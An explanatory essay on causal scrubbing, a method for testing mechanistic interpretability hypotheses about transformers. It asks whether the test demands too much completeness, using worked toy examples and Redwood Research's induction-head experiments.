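# Does causal scrubbing demand too much completeness from explanations of neural networks?

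## What does causal scrubbing test, and how is the result scored?

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of how a neural network produces its outputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published the method in December 2022. A researcher writes down which parts of the network matter for some behaviour and what each of them computes. The procedure then replaces the network's internal values in every way that ought to be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how well the network still performs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly registers whether the input is even. The test swaps in that component's value from a different even input, and the output should not change.

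Causal scrubbing is a test used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* says that researchers in the field had mostly judged their explanations with ad hoc checks that only someone deeply familiar with the case could assess. Redwood wanted something closer to automatic software testing, where a tool derives the tests from a stated property of the program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check causal claims about a model's internals. Explanations that researchers thought were broadly right have scored low on it, and people disagree about whether to blame the explanations or the test.

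### The parts of a transformer

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through the model. The embedding turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on that token, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The unembedding then converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

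No layer overwrites what came before. Each one computes something from the current vector and adds its result to it, and this running total is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, the stream is simply a sum, so that just before the unembedding:

final residual stream = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

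Causal scrubbing relies heavily on the fact that a researcher can replace one term in a sum without changing the others.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position up to that point, and softmax turns the products into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights, multiplied by one more matrix. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head moves information from, while the information itself comes from the values. In a sentence about a river, a head can carry information from "mud" and "fish" to the position of "bank", whose vector until then could equally have meant a financial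 institution. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network that processes each position separately.

The model's activations are the numbers that these parts produce on a given input. Loss measures how wrong the final prediction is. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

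### The explanation as a formal hypothesis

A mechanistic explanation picks out some of these components and says what each contributes to a behaviour. The usual check is ablation, which means knocking out a component's activation and measuring the loss. The loss should go up if the component matters and change little otherwise. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work, that ablations suit claims about which components are important but rarely test claims about what information a component handles. Causal scrubbing extends ablation to test both kinds of claim.

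Causal scrubbing requires an explanation in a fixed form so that it can be tested mechanically. The first part is the behaviour to be explained, defined as the average of a function f over a dataset D. Usually f includes the whole model, the correct label and the loss, so f(x) is the model's loss on input x. The choice of dataset determines which behaviour is being explained. For example, if each text in the dataset contains a token A followed by B and ends with a second A, the task is to explain why the model expects B again.

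The hypothesis is then a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a graph of the model's computation, with computations as nodes and arrows showing which results feed into which. It has to give exactly f(x) for every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a second and usually much smaller graph whose nodes hold things a person can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?"
- c is the correspondence, which assigns to each node of I its partner in G. Two nodes of I never share a partner, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the partners.

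Any node of G without a partner in I counts as unimportant for the behaviour.

The correspondence pairs up nodes, but it does not specify which activation stands for "yes" and which for "no". The test therefore checks the weaker claim that inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at its partner in G, so some false explanations pass. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues in which a node of the model holds 1/x but is interpreted as holding x. For positive numbers, x and 1/x sort the inputs into the same groups, so no permitted swap can expose the error, and the wrong interpretation gets a perfect score. For the same reason, the test cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

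G can be any rewriting of the model that gives the same output on every input, so it does not have to follow the model's standard architecture. A researcher can split sums into terms, merge several components into one node, or copy a component whose output serves two purposes so that each copy has its own role. The analysis of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances used a graph of five computations, in which a single node combined every term of the residual stream except the contributions of three attention heads. A more ambitious rewriting starts from a theory of what a component outputs. The researcher writes the real output as the theory's prediction plus an error term, and treats only the prediction as important. If the theory is poor, the error term contains useful information, and scrambling it raises the loss.

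This freedom permits rewritings that explain nothing. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* concedes that one could replace the model with a lookup table of its outputs or, where the model performs perfectly, with a function that always returns zero. Chan and colleagues answer that the method checks whether an interpretation is faithful and leaves it to people to decide whether it is enlightening. In the draft, they more bluntly called free rewriting one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems.

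### The procedure on a small example

"Causal Scrubbing: A Method for Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses" explains the algorithm with a toy model that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C take in the numbers, node D combines their results into an answer, and the last node compares that answer with the label. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second number is above 3, and D holds "yes" if either check succeeds. If the hypothesis is right, the third number and node C don't matter.

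For example, the inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4) are both labelled true. Since 5 and 8 are both above 3, A's activations on the two inputs are interchangeable under the hypothesis, so we can run the model on (5,6,7) using A's activation from (8,0,4). D's activations are also interchangeable, because at least one check succeeds on each input. B's activations are not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

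Values that are unimportant under the hypothesis can come from any input in the dataset, without such agreement. This applies to all of C, to the second and third numbers as inputs to A, and to the first and third numbers as inputs to B.

Under the hypothesis, the first number matters to A but not to B, so the test has to scramble it for B while preserving it for A. The ordinary graph doesn't allow this because A and B share the same copy of the number. Causal scrubbing solves this by unfolding G into a tree in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. The test can then swap an activation by changing the inputs on the branch that leads to it, while the other branches keep theirs. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, which can make the test slow, as Redwood Research acknowledged in the discussion under the post.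 A single run testing the final hypothesis about the parentheses model combines up to 51 different inputs.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. One run on the toy model could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5,6,7), and keep its label, true.
2. For D, draw an input with the same answer to "is either number above 3?", say (8,0,4). This is now the reference for everything that feeds into D.
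3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8,0,4) on the first check, say (9,1,2). For B, draw one that agrees with (8,0,4) on the second check, which fails, say (1,2,6). For C, draw anything.
4. Give A the first number 9, and take its other two numbers from a random input. Give B the second number 2, and take its other two from another random input.
5. Compute A and B from these mixed inputs, combine them with C's activation in D, and record the loss against the label from step 1.

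This run did not use the numbers 5, 6 or 7 to compute D. It kept only the fact that one of the first two numbers in the original input exceeded 3, which is all the model needed if the hypothesis is right. The scrubbed model's loss is the average loss over many such runs.

Suppose instead that the hypothesis is wrong, and that A performs both checks while B and C do nothing. The original model answers just as well as before, so its outputs don't reveal the mistake. In the scrubbed model, however, A receives its second number from a random input, so it sometimes outputs "yes" when neither number in the reference input was above 3, and sometimes misses a second number that was above 3. The loss therefore rises, even though the hypothesis describes the original model's answers perfectly.

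When a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from the same random example. If it sampled each one separately, the result would depend on whether someone had represented an attention layer as one node or as a dozen heads. Researchers can still choose to sample them separately, which makes the hypothesis more specific because it then permits more swaps. The appendix also proves that the mixture of inputs is as random as possible, provided that the values coming into each node of the interpretation occur together as often as they do on ordinary inputs.

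Most tests of a circuit (a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task) disturb only what lies outside it. Causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, inside and outside the circuit, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes in its formal restatement of the method, and it makes all the replacements in the same run. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Redwood Research's post on the method, later guessed in a comment there that nothing simpler would have worked. The method was meant to give a single number for the whole explanation, and Shlegeris saw no way to get one without applying every intervention together. Swaps made one at a time would produce separate losses with no obvious rule for adding them up, because the effect of disturbing one component can depend on whether another is intact.

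### Why the replacement comes from another input

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which inserts the component's activation from another, randomly chosen input.

On Redwood Research's reading, a component is unimportant if it carries no information about the current input that the behaviour depends on. Later layers may still rely on its activations having their usual size and spread, and extremely large values in almost any component would wreck the output. Causal scrubbing therefore substitutes an activation from another input, which keeps those properties and removes only the connection with the current input.

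Zero and mean ablation can break more than that. If a component's activations lie around a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle, a value the rest of the model never receives in normal operation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is no more neutral. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cut 71–95% of the connections in language models with at least 410 million parameters. Accuracy was under 0.4% when the cut connections were set to zero, but between 14% and 68% across the models tested with mean ablation. On this evidence, the objection is serious for zero ablation and weaker for mean ablation.

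The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises two further objections that also apply to mean ablation. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and setting one irrelevant component to its average happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high and harmful on data where it guesses too low, but neither result is evidence of what the component does.

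The other objection concerns a model trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training so that the remaining parts learn to compensate. The model normally uses module M2, but module M3 takes over whenever M2's output is zero. Setting M2 to zero therefore barely reduces performance, and M2 appears to contribute nothing. Resampling gives M2 an output from a different input, so M3 stays off and performance falls. The authors admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

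Resampling is often a harsher test than mean ablation, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why. The study kept a named set of attention heads, the circuit, and replaced the others while the model chose between two labels. When the labels were ordinary words, the circuit scored 0.5–0.9 nats (a unit of log-probability) lower under resampling than under mean ablation. There was no such gap when the labels were arbitrary symbols. The replacement prompt has the opposite answer half the time, so heads outside the circuit lower the score only if they carry evidence about the answer, which they did when the labels were words. Averaging would have weakened that evidence. Whether an explanation should lose points for leaving it out is part of the dispute over the test's strictness.

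Resampling results also depend on the dataset that supplies the replacement inputs. In the same study, restricting the reference prompts to the same kind, with the same set of labels, lowered one model's circuit-only score on the symbol tasks from +0.49 to −0.28.

### The score

The raw result is a loss, and a loss of 4 means little without something to compare it with. Redwood reported the percentage of loss recovered:

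loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is that of the untouched model. The baseline is the loss when the labels are shuffled, so that the model's output on one input is compared with the correct answer to another. Someone who knows nothing about how the model works could propose that its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. Causal scrubbing would give that hypothesis exactly the shuffled loss, so it scores 0%. This is a weak baseline. Its loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made without looking at the input, because the model is still confident, but now about the wrong things.

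Suppose the original model has a loss of 3, the baseline with shuffled labels has a loss of 7, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 4. The hypothesis has recovered (7 − 4) ÷ (7 − 3), or 75%, of the loss. Scores can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A scrubbed loss of 7.4, which is worse than the baseline, gives −10%. A scrubbed loss of 2.8 gives 105%, which can happen if the hypothesis leaves out a part of the model that raises the loss on the chosen dataset, so that scrambling that part lowers it. The method's developers describe the percentage as an arithmetic aid that is not very meaningful as a fraction.

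A hypothesis can also reach 100% without making any specific claim about the model. If every node is treated as important and every difference between inputs as relevant, no allowed replacement changes anything, and the scrubbed model is just the original. Interpreting a percentage therefore requires knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

The formula compares average losses, not individual answers. The stated reason is that matching every output would require explaining the model's noise as well, including even the behaviour of a randomly initialised network. But models that give different answers can have the same average loss. A reader of the appendix gave the example of a network that has learned the sine function and is tested on data where the correct answer is always zero. A scrubbed model that computed the cosine would have the same average squared error, and so a perfect score,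 while giving different answers almost everywhere. One of the replies was that the researcher should then choose a different measure, such as the distance between the model's output and the true sine, since the score covers only the quantity that f measures.

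## In what sense does the test demand a complete explanation?

To judge whether causal scrubbing requires too much of an explanation, we need to distinguish three properties. An explanation is correct if its claims about the model are true, and complete if it includes everything that matters for the behaviour. A correct explanation can therefore still leave out much of what the network does. An explanation's specificity is how much detail it contains, which determines how many replacements it permits.

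Consider a small network that receives four random digits and outputs their sum. Node A adds the first and second digits, node B adds the third and fourth, and a final node adds A and B. Here are four explanations of it:

- "A holds the sum of the first two digits, and B holds the sum of the last two" is correct, complete and fairly specific.
- "A holds the sum of the first two digits" is correct but incomplete.
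- "The network adds up its four digits" is correct and complete but less specific. It would be equally true of a network that added the digits one after another.
- "A holds the first digit plus the third, and B holds the second plus the fourth" is specific and accounts for every digit, but it is false, even though the total comes out right.

For a trained network, we have no such answer key, and we can't tell from a single score which property an explanation lacks. Redwood Research tested several versions of its explanation of the parentheses model. All of them included the claim that three attention heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. A version that also described how the first two heads get their information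 recovered 88% of the loss. A version that instead described the third head's inputs recovered 84%, and a version that described both recovered 72%. The extra detail allowed more replacements, so the score fell. Redwood concluded that the explanation was missing some pathways or had slightly misidentified some features, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

### A narrower meaning of completeness

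Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use the word "completeness" for something narrower. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to end a sentence. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, for example, the model should answer "Mary". Their explanation is a circuit of attention heads, and they measured performance by the logit difference, which is how far the logit for the correct name exceeds the logit for the other name. They call a circuit complete if it and the whole model perform about equally well whenever the same parts are removed from both. For every set K of parts of the circuit C, this gap should be small:

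incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here M is the whole model and F is the average logit difference.

The reason for this criterion is easiest to see in a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers "yes" if either outputs "yes". Either circuit alone matches the model's performance, so a researcher who had found only one might think the explanation was complete. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model shows that it was incomplete, because the explanation is now empty while the model still works.

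There are far too many sets K to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the worst sets by building them up one part at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit was therefore incomplete even in the narrow sense.

This criterion concerns which parts belong in the circuit. A circuit that contains all the right heads satisfies it even if the researcher is wrong about what every head computes. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what information each part carries, and it can detect the missing twin circuit without the researcher first removing the known one. An explanation that names only one of the two circuits implies that the other is unimportant, so causal scrubbing gives the other a random input. If "yes" and "no" are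 equally common, that circuit will output "yes" on half the inputs where the answer should be "no", and the model will get a quarter of all its answers wrong.

### Where the test is strict

Causal scrubbing randomises every component that an explanation leaves out, whether the researcher found that it does nothing or simply never examined it.

Causal scrubbing makes all its replacements in one run, often several layers deep, so errors in one part of an explanation can compound errors in another. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers described the result as the most aggressive prediction that follows from a hypothesis. That study tried the method on small artificial networks whose workings were known.

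Swaps also require exactly equal values. Suppose a component encodes the proportion of open parentheses in a string. A sensible check might run the model on a string with 50% open parentheses, swap in the component's activation from a string with 51%, and see whether the output barely changes. Causal scrubbing doesn't allow this swap, since the two values differ. A hypothesis must treat two inputs as either fully interchangeable at a node or not interchangeable at all, so the researcher can't specify that they are roughly interchangeable.

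This last form of strictness can protect an explanation, because a swap that the test doesn't allow can't lower the score. If no two inputs in the dataset have the same value at a node, the test never checks the claim about that node.

Still, the overall standard is hard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in transformers trained with sparse weights, which make the connections easier to trace. The researchers drew on causal scrubbing for their validation method but report that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standards. In early experiments, satisfying even one of its two conditions was much harder than passing a test with mean ablation, and they used mean ablation to validate their circuits.

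### Where the test is lenient

The researcher chooses the behaviour and the dataset, and can greatly reduce what the hypothesis has to explain by narrowing them. Chan and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If B followed A earlier in the text, a model with such heads predicts B when A appears again. It also predicts tokens similar to B after tokens similar to A, and its prediction is stronger when several tokens in a row match the earlier text. The hypothesis has to explain only the effects that occur in the chosen dataset.

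The scrubbed model only has to match the original model's average loss, so the hypothesis doesn't have to account for noise. In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a defender of this choice argued that a researcher may want to know why a model performs well in order to predict whether it will do so on new data. Random interference inside the network doesn't help with that prediction, but an explanation that left it out would do badly if we compared the two models' outputs one by one.

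Another commenter replied that some of what looks like noise may matter later. A network could contain a heuristic that affects individual answers on the test data without changing the average loss. On other data, the same heuristic might determine whether the model succeeds, and an explanation that left it out would lead to wrong predictions. This objection is strong because it is based on the same goal as the defence, predicting how the model will do on new data.

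The test also has no pass mark. Redwood's researchers were willing to accept hypotheses that preserved performance only imperfectly, even though the test permits only swaps that would be harmless if the hypothesis were exactly right. Redwood Research lists this inconsistency among the method's limitations. It is hard to see why the test should exclude swaps that would be only approximately harmless if approximate explanations are acceptable. Redwood had experimented with a version in which a hypothesis makes some swaps more likely than others, but had not settled how it should work.

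### The charge that the bar is too high

When the method came out, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda welcomed it in a comment under Redwood Research's post. Nanda was also concerned that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". The comment doesn't give the reasoning, but the argument could go like this:

1. An explanation can be true without covering everything that matters.
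2. Causal scrubbing lowers the score for what an explanation leaves out, just as it does for what an explanation gets wrong.
3. People read a low score as a sign that the explanation is false.
4. Therefore, the test leads people to reject true explanations.

A true explanation may be partial, and researchers often don't say whether theirs is. *Position* (2026) examines the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability papers. For activation patching, which replaces activations to see what changes, it finds that one of the most common assumptions is that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. It notes that work on the indirect object task did not state that its circuit covers all of them.

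People sometimes treat low scores as refutations. Chan and colleagues report that some of their own explanations scored lower than they expected, and conclude that they were wrong about how well they understood the model. The developer who called the test aggressive was unsympathetic to the complaint that it demands too much, and did not see how a hypothesis could be true and still fail. But in the same comment, the developer left open how bad a middling score is, and Buck Shlegeris, commenting on Redwood's post, suggested thinking of explanations with such scores as "partially correct".

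The argument depends most on the claim that omissions cost as much as errors. We can check this on the network that adds four digits. Let the loss be the squared difference between its output and the true sum. The original loss is then 0, and the baseline loss with shuffled labels averages 66. Different hypotheses would get these scores:

| Claim about node A | Claim about node B | Loss recovered |
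|---|---|---|
| First plus second digit (true) | Third plus fourth digit (true) | 100% |
| First plus second digit (true) | Irrelevant (false) | 50% |
| First plus third digit (false) | Second plus fourth digit (false) | 50% |
| First plus second digit (true) | No claim, left connected | 100% |
| First plus third digit (false) | No claim, left connected | 62.5% |
| No claim, left connected | No claim, left connected | 100% |

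A researcher who understands A perfectly and ignores B gets 50%, because B's value comes from a random input and the average loss rises to 33. A researcher who is wrong about both nodes also gets 50%. We couldn't tell a half-finished explanation from a mistaken one by the score alone, so the complaint has some basis.

However, the hypothesis that ignores B contains an error. It is true that A holds the sum of the first two digits, but causal scrubbing requires the hypothesis to include the further claim that nothing else matters. That claim is false, and it is the only reason for the low score.

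The researcher can withdraw that half by leaving B connected and matching it to a node in the interpretation that holds the entire input. Two inputs then count as equivalent at B only if they are identical, so the test never changes B's value. The true claim about A now scores 100%, even though it leaves B unexplained, while the false claim about A still scores only 62.5%.

This makes the hypothesis less specific. It no longer constrains B, so it would score 100% whatever B computed. A researcher who does the same for A ends up with the empty hypothesis that the whole model matters, which also scores 100%. So causal scrubbing allows incomplete explanations, but researchers must either claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant or admit that they have no explanation for it. Redwood raised the score of its induction hypothesis from 35% to 86% with edits that mostly let information flow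 through additional pathways.

Leaving parts connected also weakens the test of the claims that remain. If the connected parts carry the same information as the component under study, the model may hardly depend on that component, so even a false claim about it may barely lower the score. A score of 100% also doesn't show whether the component contributes half of the model's performance or almost none. Redwood Research preferred specific explanations, all else being equal, but had no settled way to reward them. It suggested limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps.

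### False explanations that pass

A strict test can still accept false explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* first checked the method on an artificial network that adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for every possible order, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the computation wrong. They then constructed cases in which the method failed.

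One of these networks adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2 to the result. Its answers are always off by 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. Under this hypothesis, the test draws the last entry from a random input:

- In half of the runs, the new entry equals the old one, and the error is still 2.
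- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1. This lowers the output by 2, which happens to cancel the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Squared error would have exposed the mistake, because the average would have risen from 4 to 6. The study recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, where the changes are visible. It also warns that such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because scrambling then has more room to improve some of its answers.

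Missing components can also go unnoticed when their effects cancel. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the correct token's logit, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The total is 10, so an explanation that mentions only the induction head seems to account for everything. They expect this to be rare, because the omitted effects have to cancel exactly. It is also unlikely when the dataset is the one the model was trained on, since training tends to remove components that only do harm there. But it could happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful components to a hypothesis until it reaches the target and then stops.

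Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. It proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether any of them changes the predicted loss considerably. In the induction example, the adversary could point out the inhibitory head, and the predicted logit would drop from 10 to 7. The main obstacle is that the adversary may need to rewrite the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and Redwood had no method for combining the two.

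## Why did the standard account of induction heads recover only 35% of the loss?

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test the usual explanation of how induction heads predict B after a second A when B followed the first. Many interpretability researchers already believed they understood this mechanism, but the explanation recovered only 35% of the loss.

### The two-head account

Take a story about a family called Dursley. The model's tokeniser splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up a second time, the best clue to the next token is what followed it the first time. Elhage and colleagues explained how a model finds that clue with two attention heads in successive layers:

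1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "ley" back to "urs". It adds to the vector at "ley" the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms its query from the token at that position. The query matches the key at the first "ley", because that key contains what the previous-token head left there. The induction head therefore attends to "ley".
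3. The value at that position is the token "ley" itself. The head copies it to the current position, which raises the logit for "ley".

A single layer could not do this. B and the second A start out with no information in common, so an earlier head first has to bring information about the first A to B (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

Elhage and colleagues had good evidence that the mechanism exists. The induction heads they studied kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together are useless. The heads' weights also strongly favoured attending to matching tokens and copying what came next, which fits the account. But this evidence doesn't measure how much of the heads' contribution on ordinary text comes from the mechanism.

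### The experiment

Redwood used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers used the attention patterns to pick out two second-layer heads as induction heads and one first-layer head as the previous-token head.

The researchers ran the model on web text but scored only the predictions that came after certain tokens. To choose those tokens, they compared two simple predictors. The first used only how often token B follows token A in general. The second also raised the logit for B each time B had followed A earlier in the same text, and lowered it each time another token had. A token qualified if the second predictor did better after it on average. The dataset therefore favours induction, though it still includes individual predictions where induction doesn't help. When the researchers scored all tokens, the hypotheses recovered less of the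 loss.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When Redwood replaced the two induction heads' outputs with their outputs on another, random text, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore lower the loss by 0.053, and scores in this experiment are the percentage of that reduction recovered. A score of 0% means doing no better than the model with scrambled induction heads, which is a more demanding baseline than shuffled labels.

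The hypothesis made a claim about each of the induction heads' three inputs:

- The queries depend only on the embedding of the current token.
- The keys depend only on the previous-token head, and that head passes on only the token immediately before.
- The values depend only on the embedding of the token that the head attends to.

Redwood tested each claim about an input by replacing everything that fed into that input, except what the claim said mattered, with values from another text. The test of the keys was especially thorough because it also replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern, so only the information from the immediately preceding position came from the original text.

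The claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

This hypothesis specified only which routes carry useful information to the induction heads. It didn't interpret that information, so it didn't need to sort different inputs into groups with equal values. One strict rule of causal scrubbing, that swapped values must match exactly, therefore can't explain the low score. The score was low because the induction heads used information that reached them by routes the hypothesis left out.

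### What the account left out

Redwood refined the hypothesis four times, each time looking for useful information that the previous version had scrambled.

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the token at their own position, so their outputs contain a transformed copy of that token. The induction heads can learn to read this copy along with the original embedding. The first refinement preserved these copies and, for the keys, information from other first-layer heads that tend to attend to the preceding token. This raised the joint score to 62%. The first-layer attention patterns still came from another text, so the induction heads couldn't benefit from how those patterns vary with context.

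The second refinement let queries and keys depend on three positions, a token and the two before it. An induction head may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as both "D" and "urs" do in a repeated "Dursley". Three was the smallest number of positions that captured nearly all of the effect, and the score rose to 76%.

Redwood then noticed that a few first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one attends to all previous occurrences of "Democratic". Using an attention pattern from another text destroys this behaviour, because the copies are in different places there. In the third refinement, Redwood therefore ran three such heads and the previous-token head on the real text, without scrambling, when computing the queries and keys. This recovered 91% of the loss. The researchers were happy with that score,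 but not with how vague the hypothesis had become, since it no longer made any claim about what these four heads attend to.

The fourth refinement restored much of the lost detail and recovered 86% of the loss. A first-layer head that attends to another copy of "Democratic" produces the same output as if it had attended to the current one, because both copies have the same embedding. Redwood therefore rewrote the output of each of the three copy-seeking heads as the output it would give if it attended only to its own position, plus a residual term equal to the difference between that and the real output. The test scrambled the residual term. Redwood used this rewriting for the queries and returned to the second refinement for the keys and values.

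In an appendix, Redwood improved its account of the keys a little further. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokeniser breaks the apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". Redwood used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped attention patterns only between positions of the same type. It thought this division was clearly somewhat wrong, but the change raised the score to 89%. This is presumably why the write-up's introduction gives 89%, although the last hypothesis in the main text scored 86%.

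| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. Copies through other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Residual terms scrambled for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
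| Appendix: typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The standard account did worst on the queries. The table shows that it was largely right about what the query contains but wrong about how that information gets there. The score for queries rose from 51% to 76% when Redwood let the current token's identity arrive through other heads as well, and from 87% to 97% when Redwood modelled the copy-seeking heads better. Both changes kept the original idea that the query contains the current token. Only the step from 76% to 87% added new information, from the two tokens before it. So 35 of the 46 points gained came from extra routes for the same information and 11 from information the account had missed, though the split might have been different if Redwood had made the changes in another order.

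Researchers still describe the query in the standard way. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of writing it from left to right. Every blank has the same embedding, so first-layer heads have to supply the query. The study contrasts this with ordinary language models, where the current token's embedding can supply it. Redwood's results suggest that the contrast is less sharp than that, at least in one small model.

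### Why the joint score is lower than any of its parts

In every row of the table, the joint score is within about one percentage point of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 36%, and the measured joint score was 35%.

We would expect this if the three parts of the account failed independently. Suppose an induction head helps on 100 predictions and needs a good query, key and value for each. Scrambling the extra inputs to the queries leaves 51 predictions intact. If scrambling the inputs to the keys then ruins 21% of those, about 40 remain, and scrambling the inputs to the values reduces that to 36.

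Most of the rows are weak evidence for this pattern, however, because when every part scores highly, multiplying the scores gives almost the same answer as adding up the shortfalls. In the second refinement, the parts fall short by 13, 9 and 3 points. Adding these predicts a joint score of 75%, multiplying the scores predicts 77%, and the measured score was 76%. Only the standard account separates the two rules clearly. Its shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points would leave 20% if they added up, but the measured score was 35%. The evidence also comes from a single model and a series of closely related hypotheses, so it doesn't establish a general law.

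*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) studied the same heads with a simpler relative of causal scrubbing and didn't find it. A path-patching hypothesis lists the routes through the network that matter. The test sends the original text along those routes and one other text along all the rest. The researchers applied it to all tokens, not just those where induction helps. They also took the absolute change in loss on each prediction before averaging, so that decreases on some tokens couldn't cancel increases on others.

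In one of their examples, an article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" again. A patched model that is worse at induction gives "Folk" a lower probability, so it gets a lower loss on "Jazz". Averaging ordinary losses would count this in the hypothesis's favour, while using absolute differences counts it as a discrepancy.

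On this measure, the standard account scored 49% for queries, 53% for keys and 64% for values. Their product is about 17%, but the joint score was 28%. When the researchers included copies of the tokens that come through the other first-layer heads, the three scores rose to 73%, 56% and 86%. Their product is 35%, but the joint score was 49%. The joint scores may be higher than the products because the parts failed on many of the same predictions, so that a second fault did little extra damage. The different measure and dataset may also be responsible.

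Even so, errors in separate parts of an explanation can build up. If the product pattern held, an explanation with ten independent parts that each recovered 90% would recover about 35% as a whole. The standard account got the same score with three parts, one of which recovered only 51%. Someone who saw only the joint scores would think the two explanations were equally bad.

The low score is a fair result for the account as a whole. I would not expect a joint claim to score as well as its parts. Anyone who asserts all three parts is predicting that the heads will still work when everything else is scrambled at once, and in Redwood's model they mostly didn't. If we used the explanation in place of the model, we would also face all of its errors together.

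The joint score is a poor guide to how good each part of an explanation is, and it tends to fall as the explanation becomes more detailed. Publishing the separate scores alongside the joint one, as Redwood did, largely solves this problem.

### Copying without matching

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that one of the two heads does more than induction. After they allowed for matches of up to three tokens, their hypothesis still explained only 55% of the effect. They looked at which predictions it got wrong and found that the patched model often did worse on names such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text.

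They proposed that this head also follows a cruder rule, which they called parroting: a token that has appeared once is likely to appear again, whatever came before it. The head could do this by attending more to tokens that tend to recur, such as proper nouns, and copying them. It repeatedly attended to certain names regardless of context, which fits this idea.

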